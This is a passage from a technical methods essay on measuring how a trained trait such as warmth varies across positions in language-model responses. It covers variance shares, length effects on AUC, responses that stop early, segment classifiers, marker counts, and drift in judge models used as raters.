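where V(k) is the forecast score. The share is 0 before the first token and can only rise as the opening gets longer. In Young's terms, it is the information contained in the first k tokens as a fraction of the total. It would reach 100% at the last token if the judge always gave the same text the same score. Inconsistent scoring adds variance that no opening can explain, so a real curve may stop short of that.

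The calculation must compare only responses to the same prompt. Warm replies to a bereavement and cool replies to a spreadsheet question differ from their first words, so pooling them would attribute to the opening a difference that comes from the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports, for example, that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of outputs and the choice of model explained 41%. An opening could explain only the variation between repeated outputs of one model to one prompt, which was 11% for originality and 34% for the quantity of output.

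Dividing the variance of the openings' average scores by the total variance overstates the share that the opening explains. Suppose the final scores on a prompt have a variance of 400 and the opening has no influence. With five completions per opening, the averages will still differ by chance, with a variance of 400/5 = 80, so the opening appears to explain 20%. With 20 completions it appears to explain 5%. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) describes the same error in studies of paraphrased prompts, where the simple calculation treats noisy averages as if they were exact. The remedy is to divide the variance among completions of the same opening by the number of completions per opening, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. Statisticians call this type of analysis a nested random-effects analysis of variance, and *Brittlebench* (2026) shows that it is equivalent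 to splitting the variance of language-model scores in the way described here.

The shape of the curve shows how the outcome develops. If a model either repeats a user's false claim or corrects it, the share may stay near zero for 60 tokens and then jump to 90% at the answer. If a response has four segments that each contribute independently to its warmth, the share rises in a straight line, through 25%, 50% and 75%. A curve above that line means early text influences what follows, and a curve below it means the text that decides the outcome comes late. The length at which the share passes 50% summarizes how early the outcome is decided.

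The outcome can settle at different points on different prompts, so an average over prompts may rise gradually even when the curve for each prompt has a step. Plotting some prompts separately makes these steps visible. The share also becomes unstable when a model is very consistent. If every reply to a prompt scores between 78 and 82, the share is a ratio of two tiny variances. The narrow range is more informative here, because it shows that the training and the prompt together fixed the outcome before the first token.

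### Longer texts are easier to tell apart

Some researchers will prefer to test whether a judge can tell the trained model's text from the reference model's, instead of asking how warm the trained model's text is. The judge's accuracy rises with the length of the text even when the trait is equally strong in every sentence.

Suppose a judge scores segments one at a time. Both models' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the trained model's mean is half a standard deviation higher. This separation, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 0.5. Averaging the scores of n independent segments leaves the difference between the models' means unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, so the separation becomes d′√n.

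A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the trained model scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the reference model. The difference between two such texts has twice the variance of either one, which adds a factor of √2:

AUC = Φ(d′√n / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The AUC is 0.64 for 1 segment, 0.76 for 4 and 0.92 for 16. Every segment is equally warm, though a plot of these numbers could easily look like a trait that strengthens as the response goes on.

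Segments from the same response are rarely independent. If the scores of n segments have a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging them gives a separation of d′√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)), where d′ is the separation for a single segment. Extra text then helps much less than it would if the segments were independent.

| Segments read | AUC, independent segments | AUC, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
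| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the AUC could not exceed 0.74 however long the responses were, so a curve that levels off after a few segments is not evidence that the trait has stopped.

Average scores can rise with length too, depending on the rubric. If a reply scores "yes" for acknowledging the user's feelings at any point, and each segment has a 10% chance of doing so, the share of replies scoring "yes" is 10% after one segment, 34% after four and 81% after sixteen. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested for an effect of length by asking two current models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other, and scores rose with length in both. Detailed answers may also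 be better, so the increase may not all be an artefact.

Reward models show similar patterns. Longer openings and longer responses tend to get higher rewards in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), and the gap between preferred and rejected texts widens with length in *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025). A rubric that scores how warm the text is overall, rather than whether it contains any warmth, should reduce the tendency for longer texts to score higher, but it does not address the widening gap.

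### How much text other fields need

Studies of authorship identification have measured how text length affects accuracy. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023, revised 2026) describes one study that needed about 5,000 words to attribute novels reliably in English and three other languages. At 1,000 words, more than 60% of its attributions were wrong. Checking whether two texts share an author takes much less text. On a German benchmark, F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. Cutting texts to 250 characters reduced one system's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.73 and another's from 0.92 to 0.51.

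Studies of personality find smaller gains and earlier plateaus. Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, compared personality estimates from part of a person's writing with estimates from all of it. The average difference fell below 10 percentile points at about 200 tweets or 4,000 to 5,000 words. Estimates from adjacent tweets differed more from the full-text estimates than those from random samples of the same size, as expected if neighbouring text is correlated. The opening of a response is also a run of adjacent text. Haber tested whether the estimates were stable but not whether they were accurate.

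van Mil, Rastogi and Zaidman (2021), in *Promises and Perils of Inferring Personality on GitHub*, had questionnaire results to compare against. They ran three personality tools on the first 100, 600, 1,200 and 3,000 words written by software developers. Most estimates stopped improving between 600 and 1,200 words, and for two of the fifteen combinations of tool and trait there was no consistent pattern. The errors remained large at every length.

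*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models growing portions of a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. More text did not reliably reduce the error. GPT-4's error stayed fairly steady, while the errors of three small open models fluctuated, and one of those models stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. This part of the study used only the six longest texts for GPT-4 and a single text for the comparison between models, and all the models are now old.

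The result is consistent with the formula, which predicts no improvement if each segment carries almost no usable signal. That may well have been the case here, since the models often did about as well with no posts at all. Filling in a questionnaire on someone's behalf is also harder than rating a text, because a judge who scores warmth doesn't have to infer anything about the writer. Character training may also affect a text much more than a person's agreeableness affects a status update. None of these word counts can therefore serve as a minimum length for a trait study. It is better to measure the AUC at several lengths on the models being studied.

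### Responses that stop early

Suppose half of a model's responses stop at 100 tokens and score 70 throughout, while the other half run to 400 tokens and score 30 throughout. The average is 50 up to token 100, then drops to 30 because only the long responses are left, even though no individual response's score changes. Both the local and the cumulative scores show this false drop.

A mixed set of prompts could easily produce such data, with brief replies to sad news and long replies to technical questions. Character training may also change response length. If warmth training adds a closing paragraph, responses from the trained model and the reference model will drop out at different points, and a comparison at token 300 will cover different prompts for each model.

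For cumulative and forecast curves, the researcher can keep finished responses in the average at their final score, because a finished response has a definite score. In the example, both curves then stay at 50 to the end. This doesn't work for local expression, because a 100-token response has no segment at token 300. Keeping finished responses in the average also makes openings look more predictive than they are if the researcher correlates partial scores with final ones, which was the problem with the short responses in *InCo-DPO*.

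Scoring windows of a fixed size, such as tokens 1–50 and tokens 101–150, gives the judge the same amount of text at each position. This removes the advantage of longer texts, but it doesn't remove the false drop, because only the long responses have the later window.

To remove the drop, the researcher can subtract the score of each response's first window from the scores of its later windows and average the differences. In the example, every difference is zero. If the long responses had faded from 30 to 20, the average difference would be −10. The method can't show how the short responses would have continued, so its result for token 300 applies only to responses that reach that length and the prompts that produced them.

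Another option is to group responses by final length and draw a curve for each group. In the example, this would give two flat lines, at 70 and 30. But the groups are not random samples, because the trait can affect length. A reply that turns warm near its end may add an offer of further help, which could move it into a longer group and make that group's endings seem warmer. Asking the model for answers of about 300 words would make lengths more similar, but the task being measured would be slightly different. With any method, the plot should show the number of responses behind each point.

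### Tokens or proportions

Measuring position as a proportion of the response, from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last, also solves the problem of responses that end early, because every response then contributes to every point. Bigelow and colleagues rescaled positions this way to compare seven tasks, and found that abrupt changes clustered near the end in three of them.

Measuring position as a proportion of the response can distort a depth that is fixed in tokens, though. Suppose a trait lasts for exactly 60 tokens in every response, and half of the responses are 100 tokens long and half are 400. The trait ends 60% of the way through the short responses and 15% of the way through the long ones, so the average curve falls by half at 15% and to zero at 60%, and the plot doesn't show the depth of 60 tokens. A window covering a tenth of the response is also only 10 tokens long in the short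 responses but 40 in the long ones, and the judge will score the longer windows more reliably.

Something like a warm closing line can fall at token 95 in one response and token 390 in another, so a plot by token number spreads these lines so thinly that they may not be visible. A proportional plot puts them close together at the right-hand edge, and counting tokens backwards from the end aligns them exactly. Token depth still has to be counted from the start, because the model writes tokens in that order and the length of a response isn't settled until it ends.

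## Scoring each part of the response separately

The cumulative and forecast scores both include the opening, so a very warm first paragraph can hide a cold third one. Local expression, the average score of the segment at each position, would show the difference. Measuring it requires a scorer that works on short passages, but many classifiers and rubrics work well only on whole responses. Even a good segment scorer can confuse the trait with the ordinary layout of an answer.

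### Building a segment scorer

Sentences are convenient segments because each one is grammatical and usually makes one point. But they vary in length, so a five-word greeting counts as much as forty words of advice, and the tenth sentence may start at token 120 in one response and token 300 in another. Fixed 50-token windows avoid this but split sentences. A workable compromise is to group whole sentences until they reach about 50 tokens and record where each group starts. For some traits, even a sentence is too coarse. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people mark phrases within sentences, since one sentence can both express sympathy and restate the user's problem.

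*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used 3,164 sentences with these human labels to train a yes-or-no classifier for each of ten supportive tactics, such as validating feelings or giving advice. The researchers split the data by Reddit post, so all the replies to a given post were either in the training set or in the test set. If they had split it by sentence, a classifier could have done well by recognising a post's subject. Average F1 on unseen posts was 0.80, but human writers wrote all the test replies, so this score doesn't show how well the classifiers work on text from language models.

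A trait study should test its classifier on text from both the trained and the reference model, and report accuracy separately for openings, middles and endings. A classifier that often misses warmth in the middle of a response will produce a dip in measured warmth there.

Zhan and colleagues also gave each classifier the full response as context. This helps to interpret a sentence such as "That makes sense", which could be comfort or plain agreement, but warmth elsewhere in the response can influence the score. For measuring local expression, it is safer to give the classifier only the user's message and the segment.

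### Labels for whole responses

A method that takes less work would be to give every segment the label someone has already given the whole response. This can be very inaccurate for harmful content. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each sentence in about 12,700 harmful responses to harmful prompts, and only 46.0% of the sentences were harmful. Copying the response's label would have mislabelled the other 54%.

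In a constructed example, half of the training responses are warm, 40% of the segments in those responses are warm, and all other segments are neutral. If every segment takes the label of its response, 37.5% of neutral segments (0.6 out of every 1.6) are labeled "warm". A well-trained classifier would therefore give a neutral segment a 37.5% chance of being warm, when the correct probability is zero. It would also learn anything else that distinguishes the warm responses, such as shorter sentences. Because shorter sentences run through the whole response, the classifier would detect warmth in every segment, and the trait would seem to last to the end.

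Li and colleagues also tried to find harmful words automatically by looking for tokens whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. They checked the results by hand and found them too poor to use. The divergence measure from refusal studies is therefore unlikely to label the segments of a warm answer well.

A classifier trained only on complete responses can misjudge segments even if its training labels are correct. Li and colleagues point out that moderation tools trained on complete responses perform worse on unfinished ones and tend to flag harm late. Similarly, a warmth classifier might learn that warm responses contain both an acknowledgement and some encouragement, and give a low score to a segment with only one of them. Anyone reusing a classifier built for whole responses, such as the persona classifier in *Open Character Training*,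 should first test it on segments.

Li and colleagues trained their monitor on labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses. It reached an F1 above 0.95 after processing, on average, the first 18% of a response. They designed the training so that each token's score includes information about the rest of the response. This helps stop harmful text early, but it makes the score closer to a forecast than to a measure of the trait's expression at that token.

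### Sentence scores for prompted personas

In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) scored responses sentence by sentence for personas that were prompted rather than trained. They used fifteen personas, with a high, neutral and low version of each Big Five personality trait, such as a person who is extroverted, neither extroverted nor introverted, or introverted. Twelve models, all now old, took on each persona in three tasks: answering interview questions about the trait, writing a 200-to-300-word essay about a scenario, and writing a Facebook post. Each model did each task 30 times per persona.

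The researchers split the responses into sentences with NLTK, a Python toolkit. GPT-4o then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait or chose "none of the above", in which case they left the sentence out. To check the scores, six people judged which sentence in each of 250 pairs showed more of the trait. The rank correlation between their judgments and GPT-4o's scores was between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the trait.

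Three measures summarise the scores.

accuracy = sentences in the persona's target range / all scored sentences

internal consistency = 1 − SD × 2 / (5 − 1)

retest consistency = 2 × (1 − EMD / (5 − 1)) − 1

The target range is the bottom, middle or top third of the scale. SD is the standard deviation of the scores within one response. It can't exceed 2 on this scale, so internal consistency runs from 0 to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average number of points the scores in one response would have to move to match the distribution of scores in another response to the same prompt. The researchers average the EMD over all pairs of repeated responses. Retest consistency runs from −1 to 1.

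One pair of answers from Claude 3 Sonnet shows how the measures differ. The persona was neither emotionally stable nor neurotic. One answer described "an erratic, inconsistent mess", and six of its sentences scored 1 and one scored 5. In the other answer, all three sentences scored 5. The EMD between the two answers is 6/7 × 4, or 3.43, which gives a retest consistency of −0.71. The second answer has perfect internal consistency, but none of its sentences fits the persona.

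For GPT-4o, the share of sentences in the target range depended heavily on the persona and the task.

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Facebook post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (e.g. agreeable) | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Neutral | 40% | 22% | 19% |
| Low (e.g. disagreeable) | 82% | 60% | 43% |

Shin and colleagues suggest that preference training has pushed models towards socially approved traits. They also note that the interview questions contain words directly related to the trait, which may be why low and neutral personas did better in the interviews. Across all three tasks, average accuracy was about 0.4 for the three base models and between 0.56 and 0.67 for the nine tuned ones.

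Accuracy by sentence had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy by whole response, so the two usually agree. Internal consistency added more new information, since its correlations with the older measures were only 0.40 and 0.37. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a post as someone neither conscientious nor careless. The post scored 3.08 overall, close to the middle of the scale, and counted as correct, but only 3 of its 13 scored sentences were neutral. The others scored 2, 4 or 5. In the examples that the paper prints, the score for the whole response is the mean of its sentence scores, so averaging hid this variation. A judge who read the whole post might have noticed that it was uneven.

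### Adding position

None of the three measures uses the order of the sentences. In another example from Shin and colleagues, the Mistral-7B base model wrote a twelve-sentence essay as an emotionally stable person. The sentences scored 3, 4, 2, 1, none, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 and none, which gives an accuracy of 0.7 and an internal consistency of 0.4. The first four scores average 2.5 and the last six average 4.3, so the trait seems to strengthen. If the sentences were reversed, the trait would seem to fade, but accuracy and internal consistency would stay the same, and retest consistency would treat the two versions as identical.

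Fitting a straight line to the scores takes their order into account. In the original essay, the score rises by about 0.20 points per sentence, and in the reversed one it falls by the same amount. The line accounts for 29% of the variance in the scores.

Shin and colleagues found that longer responses were only slightly less consistent than shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.31 between internal consistency and the number of sentences. This compares long responses with short ones, so it doesn't show whether a trait weakens over the course of a response.

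For a trained trait, the quantity of interest is how the gap between the trained and reference models changes with position. A researcher can estimate it by fitting this equation to the segment scores from both models on the same prompts:

score = prompt average + b × trained + c × t + d × trained × t

Here t is the segment's position in tokens, and "trained" is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the reference model. b is the trained model's lead at the start, c is the drift that both models share, and d is the change in the lead per token. If b is 30 points and d is −0.1, the lead disappears at token 300.

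A straight line fits a sudden drop poorly, so it helps to plot the average lead in each window before fitting one. Segments from the same response resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes the estimates look too precise. Resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, gives more accurate error bars. Shorter responses will still be missing from the later windows, as they are in any plot of local expression.

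The Mistral essay also shows that a trend in the scores can follow the events in a story. The task asked how the writer would react if a friend took unusually long to answer an email. The scores fall to 1 as the writer phones, texts and goes to the friend's house, then rise once the friend replies and the writer offers help and flowers. This rise therefore isn't evidence that the persona grew stronger.

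### The parts of an answer

Most assistant responses have a similar layout. They often open with a greeting or a restatement of the problem, deliver the content in the middle, and end with a summary or an offer of further help. A classifier could appear to measure warmth when it has only learned to recognise these parts.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most model replies to Reddit users follow a template that opens with paraphrase and validation, then alternates between advice or information and supportive remarks. The full template matched 83% to 90% of the replies from three language models and covered 85% to 92% of the text in those replies. It also matched 60% to 83% of replies from three newer models. For human writers, it matched 40% of replies in the first sample and 6% in the second. Because the models' replies are so regular, a sentence's position is a good guide to its function.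 If a classifier treats any restatement of the user's problem as warm, its scores will drop after the first paragraph for both the trained model and the reference model.

Li and colleagues plotted where the harmful words fell in their training responses and found them spread roughly evenly, so a classifier could not do well by memorising positions. Warm sentences may be much less evenly spread. In that case, the researcher can choose training examples so that each part of the response supplies equal numbers of warm and neutral segments.

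The subject of a response can distort the score too. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted marker phrases for two prompted personas, Nurse Reyes (a terse emergency-room veteran) and Priya (an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate). Every response answered the same message, "My sourdough starter died. What did I do wrong?" The nurse's markers included "patient" and "dosage", but also "starter", which is in the message, and "dead", which restates "died". Any sensible reply about sourdough would therefore score as a little like the nurse.

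The researchers recognised this and treated the count of the nurse's markers as a sign that the reply was on topic. They based their claims about personas on Priya's markers, such as "bootcamp" and "oh no". In a study of position, the overlap could also create a false trend. Replies tend to restate the problem early on, so the nurse's markers would cluster there and the persona would seem to fade.

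### Separating the trait from topic and layout

Comparing the trained and reference models on the same prompts and at the same positions is the most useful control, because any drop caused by the subject or the usual layout should appear in both curves. The comparison is harder to interpret if training changes the layout. For example, if the trained model adds 40 tokens of sympathy at the start, it may be giving its first piece of advice at token 60 while the reference model is on its second. Labelling each segment as opening, body or closing allows a comparison within each part. But the added sympathy may be what the training was for, so the comparison by token position is still needed.

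Some topics should be kept out of the training data and used only for testing. A classifier trained only on replies about illness and exams may have learned to treat any mention of hospitals or revision timetables as a sign of warmth. Testing it on replies about cooking or tax would reveal this, but testing it on replies to new prompts about illness would not.

A baseline classifier that receives only the topic and position of each segment shows how well they predict the trait labels without the text. If it reaches an AUC of 0.80 and the full classifier reaches 0.83, the text adds little to the prediction.

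*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* uses a related baseline, comparing classifiers that use a model's activations with one that uses only the words in a response. The word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, against 0.91 to 0.98 for the activation-based ones, so much of the difference between the responses was visible in their wording. For a trait such as warmth, a high score from words isn't a fault in itself, because the trait appears through wording. The baseline that uses only topic and position is stricter because neither is part of the trait.

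Controls like these led Sun and colleagues to abandon an experiment before any human annotation. They were trying to design a more fluent target persona, because many of Priya's markers are hesitations that a badly degraded response might also contain. They checked whether simple surface features could separate the new persona's text from the comparison text. Length separated the two, and after the researchers matched the texts for wordiness, list markers still did. Human ratings would therefore not have shown whether people were recognising the persona.

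### Occasions to show the trait

A sentence that gives the opening hours of a test centre offers little chance to be warm. If such sentences are more common late in a response, average warmth will fall even in a model that takes every chance it gets. When a trait appears only where something calls for it, the average has two factors:

share of segments showing the trait = share with an occasion × share of occasions taken

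Suppose 80% of opening segments contain a reason to offer reassurance, and the model offers it in 75% of those. The trait then appears in 60% of opening segments. If only 20% of later segments contain a reason and the model still offers reassurance in 75% of those, the trait appears in 15% of later segments. Local expression has fallen by three quarters, although the model is just as likely as before to offer reassurance when there is a reason to.

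In the study by Shin and colleagues, the option "none of the above" partly serves to mark sentences that had no occasion to show the trait. GPT-4o's sentences received a score instead of this label 95% of the time in interviews, 84% in essays and 88% in Facebook posts. For the Llama-3-8B base model, the figures were between 50% and 61%. But the option doesn't distinguish a sentence that had no occasion from one that ignored an occasion. A flat sentence at a moment that called for comfort might receive "none of the above" and drop out of the average, which would make the model seem warmer than it was. It is better to ask separately whether each segment had an occasion and whether the text took it.

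Separate raters, or separate calls to the judge model, should decide whether a segment shows the trait and whether the trait was called for, because a judge who has just read a kind remark will probably agree that kindness was called for. One option is to reduce each segment to its bare content, such as "advises two lessons", and have the judge make the second decision from that and the user's message. This works poorly for sentences meant only to reassure, because removing the trait leaves no content to judge.

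The trained model can also create occasions for the trait to appear. For example, a question about how the user is coping may create more occasions for warmth in the next few sentences. Dividing by the number of occasions would then remove part of the training's effect. Reporting both the number of occasions and the trait's rate per occasion for both models shows this part of the effect.

### Choosing the most revealing passage

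Some studies select the most informative passage of a response before scoring it. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, a user makes a claim, the assistant disputes it, and the user pushes back. The paper cuts the assistant's next reply after the statement of its position, which removes explanations unrelated to whether the assistant gave in. GPT-5 then labels the conversation, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of 100 labels.

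The same cut rules out measuring where in a reply a trait appears, because each reply has one label and all the text after the position statement is gone. If a model apologises, accepts the user's claim and then repeats the correct fact two paragraphs later, the label covers only the apology and acceptance. That is reasonable for a study of whether a model gives in, but a study of how far a trait extends into a reply would need the later paragraphs.

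Picking the strongest passage also favours long responses. If the scores of a response's segments are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it. A trained model that writes longer answers would therefore seem to have more of the trait. Recording where the selected passage begins shows where the trait peaks, but not how long it lasts. Picking the strongest passage is more useful for a preliminary question, such as whether the training had any effect.

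### Counting markers along a sequence

Counting marker phrases requires no classifier, and anyone can check the result. The search has to match whole words, because the letters "um" also occur in "number". It should also count "I'm so sorry" as one marker, not two. These corrections lowered one of Sun and colleagues' rates from 15.5 to 14.3 markers per 100 words but did not change the ranking of their conditions.

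In a small test with five longer responses, Priya's markers averaged 17.5 per 100 words over the first 40 words, 12.5 over the first 80 and 11.7 over the full text. These rates are cumulative. The first 40 words contain 7 markers on average and the first 80 contain 10, so words 41 to 80 contain 3, or 7.5 per 100 words. That is less than half the rate in the first 40 words, although Sun and colleagues describe the persona as persisting without decay. With five responses the drop could be chance, and phrases such as "oh no" and "I'm so sorry" naturally come near the start of a reply.

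Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted markers over conversations of more than 100 rounds. A software tool called Spotlight selected the markers by comparing responses written in a persona with the same model's responses without one, and listing the sets of tokens that distinguished them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, the list included "Magnificent" and the pair "Gaston" and "fights". Sets such as "As", "an" and "AI" marked the responses without a persona.

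The researchers then asked the same evaluation questions after ten lengths of conversation, from none to the full dialogue, and counted the markers in the answers. Persona markers became rarer and baseline markers more common as the conversations grew longer. The questions were the same each time, so they can't explain the shift.

Part of the shift could still come from how Spotlight chose the markers. It selected the persona markers because they were frequent in the first set of persona answers and the baseline markers because they were rare there. Some of those differences will have been chance, and chance differences shrink in any new set of answers. This explanation fits another result less well. A fresh search of answers from the end of the conversations found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than the search at the start (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%), so the two kinds of answer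 really had become more alike by then.

Their result is about rounds of conversation, but a researcher can count markers across the segments of one response in the same way. The marker list should come from a separate set of responses and draw equally from every part of those responses, because a list taken mostly from openings would make almost any trait look shallow.

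## Keeping the rater's standard the same at every position

If the average warmth score falls from 70 in the first segment of a response to 58 in a later one, the text may have become less warm or the rater may have become stricter. A change in a rater's standard is called rater drift. In a depth study, it can happen as the rater reads further into one response, as the rater works through a long batch, or when a provider replaces the judge model with a newer version.

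### Drift within one response

A rater who has just read a very warm opening may score a moderately kind sentence too low by comparison, which makes the trait seem to fade. The same opening may instead leave a good impression that raises the scores of later sentences, which hides any real decline. Raters may also notice less in some parts of a response than in others.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested whether models detect errors equally well at every position in a response. They generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to 100 instructions and made two copies of each, inserting false or harmful statements at various points in one and true or harmless statements at the same points in the other. GPT-4o told the copies apart more reliably when the error was near the beginning or end than in the middle, and it did worse on longer responses. The reward model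 Skywork did best with errors near the end, and length affected it less. Both models are now old, but *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) also reports that models find errors in financial documents most easily at the end and least easily in the middle.

Early text can also affect an overall verdict more than later text. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), false statements placed before a chain of reasoning affected judges' verdicts more than the same kind of statement placed after it. These results concern errors, and a judge may follow a different pattern for warmth. But they show that the pattern depends on the judge, so a researcher can't correct for it without measuring it.

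### Drift over a batch

Researchers often save money by having the judge model score many items in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gave five small open models the same 2,000 items per task in different random batches of 25. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, moving an item to a new batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items changed far fewer. The changes went in both directions and left overall accuracy almost the same, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. For four larger models, 6% to 15% of decisions changed.

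If a researcher puts the segments of a response into one prompt in their original order, each segment's position in the batch matches its position in the response, so any effect of batch position on the scores looks like an effect of depth. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared scores for passages judged in a batch with scores for the same passages judged one at a time. Two of its three judges gave much lower scores in the batch everywhere except at the very front. Such a judge would make an evenly warm response appear to lose its warmth after the opening.

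A judge's score can also depend on the score it gave just before. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judge models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. The other two judges also accepted more often after a rejection. If every segment of a response deserved a 70 and the judge took off 5 points after any high score, four segments would score 70, 65, 65 and 65, and the trait would look concentrated in the opening.

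Shuffling the segments stops their place in the rating order from matching their position in the response, but Li and Ding show that averaging over shuffles can still distort a comparison between two groups. Suppose a judge rates 95% of the trained model's segments as warm and 50% of the reference model's. If the judge becomes stricter by one unit on the log-odds scale for both models, the rates fall to about 87% and 27%. The gap grows from 45 points to about 60, although the texts haven't changed.

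For a judge model, the simple remedy is to put one item in each prompt, as Xie and Alanwar recommend for ambiguous items. The model keeps nothing between calls, so its standard can't drift over a batch. Human raters remember earlier items, so they need to rate items in a random order and have some way to check their standard as they go.

### An audit of judge models as raters

Switching to a new version of the judge can change scores by more than a typical depth effect. If a researcher scores the openings one month and the later segments the next, a version change in between could produce the whole fall from 70 to 58.

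Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured such shifts on student essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. Twelve judge models scored the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. This is a crossed design, in which every rater scores every item, so a difference between judges can't come from one receiving better essays. The study collected more than 100,000 scores.

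On the exam's scale of 0 to 1000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below, a gap of 219 points. All twelve judges still correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation ignores how high or low a rater's scores are overall. On the English essays, the two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges spread over 15% to 33% of it. Using one judge for openings and another for endings could create a large false trend, even if both correlated equally well with human scores.

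Five of the comparisons were between an older and a newer judge. The table gives the shift in average score on the Portuguese essays and the 90% interval for the change in agreement with human scores. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement, counts large disagreements more heavily and equals 1 when two raters always agree.

| Change of judge | Shift in score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
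| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version becomes stricter or more lenient while its agreement with humans stays the same. The data refuted this. All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, but agreement also changed in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. A team that tracked only agreement would probably have noticed the larger changes, although agreement doesn't show how far the average score has moved.

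These judges ran on a hosted service, so some of the shifts may have come from changes in the provider's software. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by running fixed copies of three pairs of open models on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. If a judge scored the segments of a response this way, every depth curve would be nearly flat. A constant offset can correct for leniency but can't recover differences missing from the scores.

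Judges may also be stricter with some texts than with others. Sunkavalli found that judges were harsher on stronger essays in two of the four sets of English essays, which compresses the scores. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A judge that compressed warmth scores this way would make a real fade look smaller, and a single correction for severity wouldn't fix it.

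The audit also measured halo, the tendency for an overall impression to influence the scores for separate qualities. The planned comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained humans, but the two groups scored different essays with different rubrics. When judges scored the same English essays as the human raters, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with humans as unresolved. The evidence for a remedy was clearer, since scoring each quality in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. The audit measured halo only between qualities, but a judge that scores all the segments of a response in one call could plausibly show halo between segments too.

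### How judges react to length and truncation

Cutting responses at different points gives the judge texts of different lengths, many of them unfinished. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol unexpectedly rated 35 truncated answers from a dental hygiene coach slightly more complete than 365 untruncated ones, at 0.807 against 0.781 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale moves in steps of 0.25, so the gap would disappear if four of the 35 truncated answers had scored one step lower.

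The truncated answers were also long. They had reached a limit of 1,536 tokens, nearly always because the model had finished its feedback and then added repeated, unrelated or invented text, so an answer could cover all the clinical points before the cut. The other four judges rated these answers less complete than the rest, and GPT-6.1 Sol itself scored them much lower for relevance, at 0.479 against 0.988. The result is a reason to test a judge on cut text before using it, but it doesn't show how judges treat the first 50 tokens of a good answer.

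Judges vary widely in how much they prefer longer text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than humans did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less. When humans called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 cases in which judge models and people disagreed strongly about interview answers. Ten of these cases involved short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the models mostly rated lower than people did. Judge models might also rate a short closing segment lower than people would.

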